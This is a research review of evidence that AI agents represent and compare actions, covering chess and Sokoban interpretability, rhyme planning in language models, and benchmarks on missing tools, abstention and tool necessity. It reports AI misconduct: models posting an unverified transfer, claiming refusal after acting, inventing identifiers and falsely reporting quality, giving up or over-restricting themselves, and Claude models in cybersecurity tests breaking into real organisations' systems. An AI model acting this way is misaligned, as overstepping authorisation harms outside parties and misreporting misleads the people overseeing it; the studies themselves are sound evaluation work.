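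Interventions test whether a network's activations affect its output. Researchers can set some activations to zero (ablation), replace them with activations from a run on a different input (patching), or add a chosen pattern to them (steering). If the output changes as predicted, those activations help cause it. A large enough change can disrupt a network regardless of what the activations represent, so experimenters compare the intervention with random changes of similar size. An intervention that has no effect is hard to interpret, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere. Researchers also use these methods to study whether a language model needs a tool and whether its reports about its inner states are accurate.

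Probing and steering don't automatically reveal unchosen actions. If a probe is trained on what an agent went on to do, its labels include only chosen actions. Steering an agent towards a different action shows that it can take that action, but not that it represented the action beforehand. Evidence that an agent compares actions has to involve at least two of them, including one that it doesn't take.

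### Chess: one line of play, then two

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for planning in Leela's policy network. The network has 15 layers and keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, which makes information about a particular move relatively easy to find. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved but a weaker version did not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4 on the third move, counting each player's turn separately.

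If Leela looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its decision to play the knight move. To test this, the team made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, that greatly altered Leela's preferred move but barely affected the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original position, but replaced its activations for one square with those from the altered position. Doing this for the third move's square in layer 10 had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct move from 50 to 13 per cent. The most influential other square, excluding the altered square and the first move's square, had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50 to about 37 per cent.

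Jenner and colleagues also examined attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions, here the squares of the board. One head in layer 12 often carried information from the third move's square to the first move's square. The team set the number controlling this connection to zero, one of roughly 1.5 million such numbers in the network. In more than 10 per cent of puzzles, the effect was at least as large as a fall from 50 to 18 per cent. Other heads connect squares that a particular piece can travel between, such as a "rook head" for rooks. Blocking these heads from using the third move's square, which should hide the consequences of that move, had an effect at least this large in 60 per cent of puzzles.

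Finally, a probe predicted the third move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on a randomly initialised network. Together, these findings are good evidence that Leela represents future moves and uses them to choose the current one. However, they cover only difficult puzzles that have one winning line and in which Leela chose that line. Jenner and colleagues note that they didn't test whether Leela compares different lines of play.

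*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested this on 609 puzzles with two good first moves, one beginning line A and the other line B. Leela gave each move a probability of about one half. Patching the square of B's first move made Leela more likely to play A, and vice versa, but this might show only that the two moves compete for probability. More informatively, patching the square of B's third move often made Leela more likely to begin line A, so what would happen later in one line affected whether Leela started the other.

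This is the clearest evidence that Leela represents more than one alternative with some of its consequences. It doesn't show a separate stage in which Leela weighs the lines against each other. The probabilities of all the legal moves must add up to one, so anything that weakens the case for B tends to raise the probability of A. The network might evaluate each line separately and compare them only when it calculates these probabilities. That would still fit McCarthy's theory, which requires only that the agent pick the action whose result it prefers. Cruz chose positions in which the two moves were almost equally attractive, so the result may not hold when one move looks much better from the start. Cruz also acknowledges that the experiments can't settle whether Leela is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

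The probes found information about the opponent's replies, but patching the squares of those replies had no significant direct effect when they differed from the squares of Leela's own moves. Cruz suggests that the network may use this information indirectly. The probe results alone would have made the replies seem more important to Leela's choice than the patching could confirm.

### A winning move that the network doesn't play

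Leela can also find a winning line and then play a different move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) showed this by feeding activations from Leela's earlier layers directly into its output stage, which reveals the move the network would choose if it stopped there. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final one. The researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", and in 45.6 per cent of them the abandoned line led to checkmate.

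Sandmann and colleagues repeated the tests that Jenner's team had used and found that look-ahead was working normally. In the forgotten puzzles, a probe read the third move of the winning line with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in puzzles that Leela solved. The failures seemed to come from the last layers, which increasingly favoured safe moves. Most of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3 per cent of cases Leela replaced the solution with a quiet move. To test this explanation, the team steered the network to put less weight on the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led Leela to solve 519 puzzles it had previously failed and fail 129 it had previously solved, so favouring safe moves was sometimes useful.

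Here the network represents an action that it doesn't take, along with moves that would follow. Leela's second output estimates the chance of winning from a given position. In 97 per cent of forgotten puzzles, it rated the position after the correct move more highly than the position after the move Leela chose. Leela chose the other move because of a general preference for safety. A program that applied McCarthy's second formula to those two moves, with this output as Prefers, would nearly always have picked the correct one.

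This result makes it harder to find out what an agent knows about its options. We can't tell from the agent's choice that it found a better alternative, and finding that alternative inside the network doesn't let us predict the choice. The engine does recover the forgotten solutions when given enough search time, which is some support for making the comparison explicit.

### Sokoban: two routes and one winner

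Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to finish. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game from rewards alone, without being given a model of what its actions would do or a procedure for searching through them.

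They trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it, if at all. Each probe used only the 32 activations that one layer of the network keeps for that square. The probes did far better than similar ones trained on the board itself, and the predicted directions usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets. When the team made the player stand still for the first five steps, the predictions became more accurate during the wait, although nothing on the board changed. This suggests that the network was using the time to improve a plan.

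Bush and colleagues then tried to change the plan. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, and the network normally took the short one. They used patterns learned by the probes to steer the network to represent "never" on squares along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. Doing this in the third layer made the player walk the long route in 98.8 per cent of trials, compared with 27.8 per cent for random patterns. The same method made the player push a box along the longer route in 80.6 per cent of trials, compared with 4.1 per cent for random patterns.

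The plans affect behaviour, but the evidence that the network evaluates them is less systematic and consists of examples. In one example, the probes show a direct route for a box, which turns out to be blocked, and then a longer route that replaces it. The network represents these two alternatives one after the other. The probes couldn't have shown it holding two rival routes from the same box at once, because they give only one direction for each square. They were also trained on what the player eventually did.

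Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, avoided this problem in a closely related network by reading individual activations instead of using probes. They found that separate groups of activations, which they call path channels, represent movement in each direction, so two directions can be active on the same square. To test whether the network relied on these channels, they erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps. The rate of solved levels fell by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent when they did the same to the remaining channels. Changing the channels for the player's movement redirected the network in 53.2 per cent of cases, compared with 20.7 per cent when using patterns from earlier probes. Taufeeque and colleagues think this is because the probes had also picked up activations that merely tended to accompany the plan.

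They then built a level in which a box could reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. At first both routes were active at similar strengths, but within two steps the slightly stronger one had suppressed the other. When the team removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. The network had represented two complete alternatives and used these connections to eliminate one.

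It is less clear that the network chooses the route with the better result. Obstacles send negative signals back along a route, so the network rejects a dead end because of where it leads. But when two routes are open, their length doesn't directly affect their strength, even though every step reduces the player's reward. The network extends its routes a few squares at a time, and usually chooses a short one because it connects first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the network take the longer of two routes. Choosing between open routes is therefore more like a race than the comparison of outcomes in McCarthy's formula, though both will usually select the same route.

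### Planned words in language models

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, writes a rhyming couplet, it chooses a rhyme before starting the second line. Because a language model writes one token at a time, it could instead wait until the end of that line to look for one. The researchers broke the model's activations down into features, patterns that often correspond to a recognisable word or idea. Features for possible rhyme words were already active at the line break. After a first line ending in "grab it", these included "rabbit" and "habit".

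The model would normally have ended the next line with "rabbit". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the feature for that word, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. They could also make the line end with a different word by injecting that word. These changes worked only when made at the line break.

The model had two candidate words active at once, including one it wasn't going to use. This comes closer to showing that a model represents a set of options than most of the evidence from games does. But an active feature for "habit" shows only that the word was a candidate, not that the model had predicted what a line ending in "habit" would be like and compared it with one ending in "rabbit". The successful injections are even weaker evidence about alternatives, because the researchers supplied the new word.

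Two later studies tested more models. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes the work on Claude as qualitative and uses simpler steering methods that are easy to apply to many models. Steering could change both a model's rhyme and its answer to a question. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) sets a stricter standard for planning, which requires the planned word to also shape the text leading up to it. For example, a model that plans to write "accountant" should write "an" before it, not "a". Among open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, this ability increased with size.

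Couplets were harder for the Qwen models. The experimenters multiplied the features for the original rhyme sound by −3 and those for a different sound by 7. The larger models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, switched to the new rhyme. But *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* found no sign that the planned rhyme shaped the words before it, and even the larger models seldom planned far ahead. Planning ability grew with size, and the models behind today's leading agents are much larger than these, so the results are a poor guide to what those models can do.

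A more basic limitation is that all these models were completing text. A model that picks a rhyme is choosing among outputs, but its choice affects only the poem. None of the rhyme experiments tested whether a model predicts what a tool call will do.

The method that Cruz used on chess could be adapted to the booking agent. Suppose the agent is about to pay for the Wednesday flight, and the main alternative is to message the traveller. Researchers could run the agent again with an automatic reply in the inbox saying that the traveller can't be reached until Friday, which would make asking useless. They could then patch the activations for that reply into the original run. If the agent became more likely to pay, its choice probably depended partly on what it expected a message to achieve. As a control, they would also need to patch in the activations for an unrelated email, in case any new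 message had the same effect.

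## Knowing which actions the surroundings allow

An agent can compare its options carefully and still be wrong about which options it has. If the travel company's payment tool is missing, the agent can't buy a ticket, however well it compares the two Lisbon fares. Feasibility awareness is the ability to recognise whether a task can be done with the actions currently available. Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025) call it solvability awareness in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*. In their account, it depends on whether a suitable tool exists and whether the agent's plan is complete enough to fill in the tool's inputs. Judging whether the agent needs a tool at all is separate, because it depends on what the model can do unaided.

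Agents make three kinds of error about the actions open to them. The first is inventing an action. Without a payment tool, the booking agent might call a "buy_ticket" tool that doesn't exist. The second is failing to notice that an action is missing. The agent might go on comparing fares and filling in the calendar without realizing that it can't pay. The third is misjudging what an available action does. With the payment tool restored, the agent might pay in the mistaken belief that it can cancel later. A harness normally blocks the first error, because it rejects calls to tools that aren't on its list, but the mistaken payment in the third goes through.

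### Inventing actions

Strong models rarely invent a tool when they can see the full list. In *ComplexMCP*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 47 tasks in simulated office, shopping and messaging software, along with descriptions of more than 300 tools. They counted malformed calls, meaning calls with made-up tool names or arguments that broke the schema. Gemini 3 Flash and four Claude models averaged zero, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B averaged more than six per task. When Gemini 3 Flash saw only the 30 tools whose descriptions best matched the request, it made about one malformed call every two tasks, probably because the list left out tools needed for intermediate steps.

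*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested how models respond when they have no useful tools. Each request, such as asking for the current time in a named village, required one particular tool, but the model received either no tools or one irrelevant tool. With no tools, the small model Qwen2.5-7B made up a tool or its output in 34.8 per cent of cases. Reinforcement learning on tool use raised this to 41.4 per cent when the model called tools directly, and to 90.2 per cent when it had to reason first. Training on mathematics problems without tools also raised the rate. The model's ability to follow instructions hardly changed, so a general decline doesn't explain the result.

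The newer Qwen3-32B did much better, inventing tools in 5.1 per cent of cases without reasoning and 8.8 per cent with it. But when it had one irrelevant tool, it misused that tool or invented a more suitable one about half the time. Having a tool to call seems to make it harder for a model to conclude that it can't do the task.

Models also invent inputs for real tools, which a harness is less likely to catch. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a factory agent that had to report on defects at a bonding station. The agent made up the identifier "BOND-1", got no matching records from the database, and reported that the station's quality was excellent. In a later experiment with 72 calls to tools that accepted any text, the model made up 43 per cent of the identifiers.

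*Lightweight Tool Probing* (2026) describes a case similar to the booking agent's, in which the tool for booking flights was missing at first and became available later. Two agents instead called a traveller-verification tool with invented passport data, and never booked the flight. Another waited and booked it once the tool appeared.

### Making a task impossible

To test whether agents notice that a tool is absent, researchers need tasks that really can't be done without it. Removing a tool at random isn't enough, because another tool may do the same job. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, developed an automatic method called FeasiGen that starts from solvable tasks. Three models (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) attempt each task, and FeasiGen removes the tools that all the successful runs have in common:

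C = S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ S₃

T′ = T \ C

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the sets of tools used in the three runs, and C is the set used in all three. T is the original tool list, and T′ is the list after the removal.

Suppose the traveller has chosen the Wednesday flight and asks the booking agent to buy it, giving its reference code. One model checks the calendar, then pays. Another searches again to confirm the price, then pays. A third pays and emails the traveller a confirmation. Only the payment tool appears in all three runs, so FeasiGen removes it and leaves the other three tools. The agent should now stop and report that it has no way to pay. If it instead adds the flight to the calendar and tells the traveller that the trip is booked, that counts as a false continue.

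Three successful runs can easily miss another way to complete the task. In this example, the agent could email the company's travel desk and ask someone there to buy the ticket. If that would work, then by McCarthy and Hayes's definition the agent can still get the ticket. Cheng and colleagues therefore had two people check 283 of the tasks, and the checkers confirmed that 94.7 per cent were impossible. In eight of the 15 tasks that failed the check, a remaining tool could replace the missing one, as when a search engine replaces a dictionary.

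FeasiGen also requires a fixed list of tools. An agent that can write and run programs might build a tool it lacks. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the natural next step after an agent notices that a tool is missing.

The method turned four existing benchmarks into 1,036 impossible tasks, which Cheng and colleagues gave to nine models. The false-continue rate is the share of these tasks on which a model failed to stop. Averaged over the four benchmarks, this rate ranged from 23.5 per cent for GPT-5.5 to 73.9 per cent for Qwen3.5-9B. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed more of the original tasks than any other model but continued on 54.6 per cent of the impossible ones. Continuing until the task failed used two to five times as many tokens as stopping.

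Cheng and colleagues instructed every model to judge whether the task was feasible before starting. If a tool was missing, the model was to reply only with "STOP" and the reason, without trying workarounds or answering from its own knowledge. The test therefore doesn't show whether models would check feasibility unprompted, as the booking agent would usually have to.

The instructions also make a false continue harder to interpret. Cheng and colleagues examined 100 cases and found that in 91 of them the model had written a final answer without calling any of the required tools. They suspect that models had memorised answers from the public benchmarks. Such a model disobeyed the instructions, but it may have known that the tool was missing. Cheng and colleagues describe these cases as correct completions, but the number they report for each model equals its total number of false continues,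 so it is unclear how many answers were right.

### A planner and an executor

Dividing the work between two models reduced false continues. One model, the planner, breaks the task into steps and identifies what they require before the other, the executor, calls any tools. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate fell from 54.6 per cent when working alone to 17.5 per cent when GPT-5.5 planned for it. Much of this improvement could come from GPT-5.5's better judgement rather than from the division of work, because GPT-5.5 alone had a rate of only 23.5 per cent. Comparing each model's rate when working alone with its rate as a planner is more informative.

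| Model | False-continue rate alone | Rate as planner, with different executors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 12.6–17.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 15.8–19.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 7.3% (one executor) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 57.8% | 2.6–4.1% |

All four models did better as planners than alone, and the two worst became the best. Listing a task's requirements first may expose a missing tool that an agent would otherwise discover only halfway through. However, Cheng and colleagues tested the pairs only on impossible tasks. A planner that rejected every task would have scored perfectly, so some of the improvement may come from excessive caution.

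Reasoning before answering had mixed effects. It reduced false continues from 75.7 to 61.1 per cent in Qwen3.5-35B and from 72.4 to 57.8 per cent in Qwen3.5-122B. Yin and colleagues, by contrast, had found that reasoning made the problem worse. In the largest Qwen3.5 model, reasoning raised the rate from 40.0 to 44.7 per cent because the model tended to suggest outside services instead of stopping. The effect probably depends on whether training encouraged the model to use extra reasoning to check its tool list or to look for something helpful to do anyway.

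### Stopping only when there is a reason to

Agents can also give up too easily. In ComplexMCP, GPT-5.1 averaged fewer than three valid tool calls per task and succeeded on 19 per cent of tasks, while human volunteers averaged about ten calls and succeeded on 94 per cent. Li and colleagues observed that the model often apologised and quit after recoverable errors. *OptionWorld* (2026), a test of long-term personal assistants, examined 2,096 failures. In 21.3 per cent, the main problem was that the agent didn't take or adjust an available action, and in 18.9 per cent it had restricted itself in ways the task didn't require.

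*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures both kinds of mistake with 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair are identical except for one change to the request, the tools or the simulated environment. The agent should act in one version, and refuse or ask for clarification in the other. It gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random can't score above 25 per cent.

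Of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5 per cent, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4 per cent, and GPT-4o scored lowest at 33.0 per cent. On average, models handled 80.6 per cent of the tasks where they should act and 59.1 per cent of those where they shouldn't. They were no more careful when a mistake would change something in the environment than when it would only produce a bad report.

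Of the eight reasons for stopping, models handled missing tools best, getting 67 per cent of these pairs right on average, compared with 28 per cent for conflicting evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly stopped on every missing-tool task whose solvable version they had completed. This is strong evidence that these three models can detect a missing tool, at least in the situations that Liu and colleagues built.

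Some models had more trouble when the missing tool was a safety check and the main action still worked. In one case, an agent had to verify a $500 transfer before posting it but had no verification tool, so it could make a transfer but not the verified one the task required. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that the tool was missing and posted the transfer anyway. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the models monitored the problem but did not use that information to control their actions.

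Many other failures may also have occurred because agents noticed a reason to stop but carried on. In 74 per cent of the failures where the reason emerged only during the task, the agent had already received it in a tool result. In 2.6 per cent of the tasks where agents should have stopped, they took the action and then told the user that they had refused.

### Plans with a missing or broken tool

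*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on planning, without having them carry out the plans. It included 400 impossible tasks, some made by removing a tool. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 75 per cent of the tasks with a missing tool, compared with 16 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 2 per cent for Qwen3VL-30B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 72 per cent of tasks with contradictory requirements, so a general unwillingness to refuse doesn't explain its low rate on tasks with a missing tool.

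In another part of their study, Sun and colleagues replaced a tool's result with an error and added a substitute tool. Qwen3VL-235B switched to the substitute in 77.7 per cent of cases, but refused only 7 per cent of tasks when a tool was missing. Unlike a failed tool call, a missing tool puts no error message in the model's input, so the model has to work out what the task requires and compare that with the list of available tools.

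Newer models may be better at this, but the evidence is mixed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled 86.1 per cent of the missing-tool pairs in AgentAbstain, compared with Sonnet 4.5's 16 per cent in the planning test. This gap can't be attributed to the newer model, because AgentAbstain lets an agent work step by step, while the planning test asks for a complete plan at the start. Within AgentAbstain, newer Claude and Gemini models were better at stopping than older ones, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models improved at acting but got worse at stopping. The newest models in AgentAbstain were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither benchmark has results for the stronger models released since.

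An agent that stops may also need to start again. In *RealControlBench* (2026), a scripted follow-up supplies the missing tool or information, and the agent should then make the call. Stopping can thus give an agent more options, as it can when a robot asks people for help.

### Misjudging what an action does

An agent may have the right tool but expect the wrong result from it. Lin and colleagues attribute many such errors to incomplete or misleading tool descriptions, and others to tools that have changed since the model was trained. In the planning benchmark, Sun and colleagues found mistakes about what a tool does in 2.3 per cent of GPT-5's complete plans and 25.6 per cent of those from InternVL3.5-30B, a small open model.

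An agent can know what a tool does and still misuse it if it is wrong about the situation. Li and colleagues found that agents often assumed nothing was left over from earlier activity. In one shopping task, the cart already contained a banana, but the agent added the new item and checked out without looking at the cart, so it bought both. The booking agent would make the same mistake if it paid for a basket that still contained a hotel room from an earlier search.

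Errors of this kind don't always ruin a task. *StateMirror* (2026) examined 4,398 runs by coding agents and found that 43.9 per cent contained what it calls hallucinated tool calls, which it links to weak grounding in the environment. They occurred in 46.6 per cent of failed runs and 32.3 per cent of successful ones. A coding agent can often see an error and try again, but trying again doesn't undo an irreversible action.

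Far more serious errors occurred in cybersecurity tests of Claude models. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. In four incidents, they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. An action that is harmless in a simulation can do damage outside it, so a model that is wrong about where it is will also misjudge the effects of its actions.

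Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents in July 2026 and described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that their surroundings were simulated. That September, Anthropic added the fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* and concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards this belief. When researchers showed individual tool results to separate copies of Claude Mythos 5 without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than the model had been during the incident.

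The researchers also reran parts of the incident with clearer evidence that the systems were real. Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions didn't change meaningfully until the evidence was unambiguous, so a mistaken belief probably doesn't fully explain its behaviour. Anthropic acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on the model's own statements.

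The other models went wrong in different ways. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and concluded it was a complete replica. It stopped when it realised its mistake, although in most reruns it carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise permitted the attack. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Its main error was about what it was allowed to do, so getting better at recognising real systems would not have been enough to prevent it.

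Anthropic later recreated the Mythos 5 scenario in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. This time they were right, so the lower rate doesn't measure how well they would recognise a real system.

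## Knowing what one can do without help

A tool list shows what an agent is allowed to do, but not how well it can do it. Suppose the traveller asks the booking agent what three nights in Lisbon will cost in dollars, after city tax and a company discount. The agent can work this out in its reply or call a calculator, if it has one. The better choice depends on how reliably the model does arithmetic.

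An agent's competence at a task is how often it would succeed in repeated attempts with given resources. It knows its competence to the extent that it can predict this rate before trying. It still has to use that prediction when choosing what to do. For example, it should call a calculator if it expects to get a sum wrong, but can answer directly if it expects to get it right. An agent that skips a calculator it needed may have overestimated its arithmetic, or it may have estimated it well but not acted on the estimate.

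### Judging which tools a task needs

Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, built a benchmark called KAware to separate these two failures. Of its 1,076 tasks, 310 require outside tools, 398 are ones a language model should manage alone, such as translating or summarising, and 368 mix the two. They tested 18 models under two conditions. In the knowing condition, the model can't carry out the task and only lists the tools it would need. In the acting condition, it works normally while the researchers record which tools it calls.

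They score both conditions by overlap:

J(X, T) = |X ∩ T| / |X ∪ T|

T is the set of tools the task requires, and X is the set the model listed or called. The score is the number of tools in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

Suppose the traveller wants a list of flights to Lisbon and a Portuguese translation of a short note to the hotel. The agent has a search tool and a translation tool, but only the flights require a tool, so T = {search}. If the model lists only the search tool, its knowing score is 1/1 = 1. If it then calls both tools, the set of called tools and T have one tool in common out of two in total, so its acting score is 1/2.

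When a task needs no tools, T is empty, and a model scores 1 if it lists or calls none and 0 otherwise. GPT-5 correctly listed no tools for 94 per cent of these tasks but called none on only 59 per cent. On 39 per cent, it correctly judged that it needed no tool but called one anyway.

| Model, on tasks that need no tools | Knowing | Acting | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.2% | 58.5% | 60.8% |
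| GPT-5.5 | 68.1% | 32.7% | 86.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 44.7% | 14.5% | 96.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 13.3% | 18.6% | 96.0% |

Every model scored at least 96 per cent for knowing on tasks that do require tools, but these scores are less revealing because a model that always asked for tools would also do well.

The last column shows why success rates can hide poor judgement. An unnecessary tool call wastes time and money but rarely makes the answer wrong, so Qwen3-Max could pass 96 per cent of the tasks while making unnecessary calls on more than 80 per cent of them.

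The same column also gives reason to doubt the labels. Seven of the 18 models avoided tools on more than 40 per cent of these tasks, and six of those seven passed only about 60 per cent. Of the other 11, ten passed at least 83 per cent. Avoiding tools shouldn't have lowered the pass rate if they were unnecessary. The models differ in many other ways, but some tasks may have been harder than their labels implied, or GPT-4.1, which graded the answers, may have favoured those that used tools. A model can also classify a tool as unnecessary and still call it to check its work, which isn't always a mistake.

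Li and colleagues applied the same labels to all 18 models and acknowledge that the boundary will move as models improve. If limits differ between models, fixed labels can't measure whether each model knows its own.

### Measuring each model's own limits

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, labeled whether each question required a tool separately for each model. They had each model answer each question ten times without tools. If all ten answers were correct, they labeled a tool unnecessary for that model, and otherwise necessary. They then offered the model a calculator for arithmetic questions or a search tool for factual ones, and recorded whether the model used it.

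The four small open models tested misjudged whether they needed a tool on 26.5 to 54.0 per cent of arithmetic questions and 30.8 to 41.8 per cent of factual ones. Qwen3-8B called the calculator unnecessarily on 38.2 per cent of the arithmetic questions and failed to make a necessary call on 3.5 per cent, whereas Llama-3.2-3B failed to make a necessary call on 39.0 per cent. On the factual questions, however, Qwen3-8B missed more necessary searches than it made unnecessary ones.

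Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, studied the same decision with a more varied benchmark, When2Tool. It covers three reasons an agent might need a tool:

- The calculation may be too large. A model can add 20 and 20, but not reliably multiply two twelve-digit numbers.
- The model may not have the information. It probably knows the capital of France, but it can't know the date of a treaty that the researchers invented.
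- The procedure may have too many steps. A model can predict the output of one line of code more reliably than that of a long loop.

Each kind of task comes in easy, medium and hard versions. Without tools, the six models tested solved on average 69 per cent of the easy tasks, 54 per cent of the medium ones and 16 per cent of the hard ones. Sun and colleagues used these runs to label each task for each model, counting a tool as necessary if the model failed without one.

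The models called tools far too often. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling models that tools were expensive reduced the number of calls but also discouraged useful ones. For Qwen3-4B, each call avoided on a hard task reduced accuracy about two and a half times as much as one avoided on an easy task.

Asking models to reason, before acting, about whether they needed a tool helped the Qwen models somewhat on easy tasks but badly hurt the Llama models. Accuracy fell from 79.5 to 31.2 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and from 83.1 to 47.9 per cent for Llama-3.3-70B. The Llama models wrote that they intended to call a tool but almost never followed this with a valid call. They may simply have lost track of the required format.

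### Reading the need for a tool from activations

Sun and colleagues then trained a probe on each model's activations just before it began its reply, to predict whether the model would need a tool. They measured accuracy by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random task the model failed without tools than to a random task it solved. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The probes scored between 0.89 and 0.96 on new tasks, and above 0.9 for the two Llama models that had stopped making valid tool calls.

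The team's method, Probe&Prefill, uses the probe's prediction to choose how the model's reply begins. If the predicted need for a tool is below a chosen threshold, the software starts the reply with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise, it starts the reply with a sentence saying that the model needs a tool. The model then continues the reply and can still depart from what the opening sentence suggests. With a threshold of 0.5, the method reduced tool calls by 38 per cent across the six models and lowered accuracy by an average of 1.7 percentage points.

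Results varied widely between models. Qwen3-4B made 38 per cent fewer tool calls and lost only 0.7 points of accuracy, while Llama-3.1-8B lost 9.8 points. Llama-3.3-70B gained 5.2 points, but its accuracy stayed near 88 or 89 per cent at every threshold, even when changing the threshold changed the sentence that most replies began with. The gain therefore probably came from starting replies with a sentence about tools, whichever sentence it was, rather than from the probe's output.

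The probe was also only moderately better than asking the model. In one comparison, Qwen3-4B answered yes or no when asked if it could solve the task without tools, and the software used the probability of "no" in place of the probe's score. At about 0.76 calls per task, this gave 87.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 90.4 per cent for the probe. So the model can also use some of the information the probe finds when it answers a direct question.

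### Does the model know its own ability?

From these results, Sun and colleagues conclude that models "already know" when they need tools and fail to act on this knowledge. But a probe could do well by detecting how hard a task is for language models in general. A person can tell that multiplying two twelve-digit numbers is harder than adding 20 and 20 without knowing anything about Qwen3-4B.

The probes did more than sort tasks into easy and hard, since their AUROC was still between 0.83 and 0.96 among tasks with the same difficulty label. However, each level mixes 15 kinds of task, so a probe that recognised the kind of task could often predict failure within a level. For example, the easy level includes both small sums and the MD5 hash of "hello", a 32-character string that a model could give only if it had memorised it.

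Sun and colleagues trained a second probe on Qwen3-4B's activations to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones, without using the model's actual results. At about 0.46 calls per task, Probe&Prefill achieved 84.8 per cent accuracy with the original probe and 82.2 per cent with the difficulty probe. The original probe was trained on 900 examples and the difficulty probe on 600, so this small advantage may not come from information about the model's own ability. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't rule out reliance on superficial signs of difficulty.

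A more decisive control would use two models with different abilities. If Qwen can do a calculation without a tool and Llama can't, a probe that detects only general difficulty will make the same prediction for both and be wrong about one. Researchers could train two probes to predict Qwen's failures on the same tasks, one from Qwen's activations and the other from Llama's. They would then compare the probes only on tasks where one model succeeds and the other fails. If the probe trained on Qwen's activations did better, those activations would contain information about Qwen's ability that Llama's lack.

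In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) ran this control on question answering without tools, using three models of similar size. On the full sets of questions, a model's own activations generally predicted its success only about as well as another model's did. This was partly because any two models both succeeded or both failed on about 80 per cent of factual questions and 75 per cent of mathematical ones. On the questions where the models differed, a model's own activations predicted its success about 5 per cent better for factual questions and no better for mathematical ones.

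Nobody seems to have run this control on tool use. Sun and colleagues already have activations and results from six models on the same tasks, so it would need little new data. If the findings carry over, a model's activations may contain some information about whether it can recall a particular fact, perhaps because recall has already begun to succeed or fail. For large calculations, the probe would mostly detect how hard the problem is, which any model's activations would reveal.

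Other work on question answering also suggests that difficulty explains much of what probes find. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations improved predictions of correct answers by at most about 3 percentage points over the best prediction from the prompt and the question's difficulty category. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained two large models to predict which questions each would get right, and Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama3-70B's successes better than Llama3-70B did. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), features of the question predicted success across different questions about as well as activations did, but activations still helped to distinguish two answers to the same question, where the difficulty is identical.

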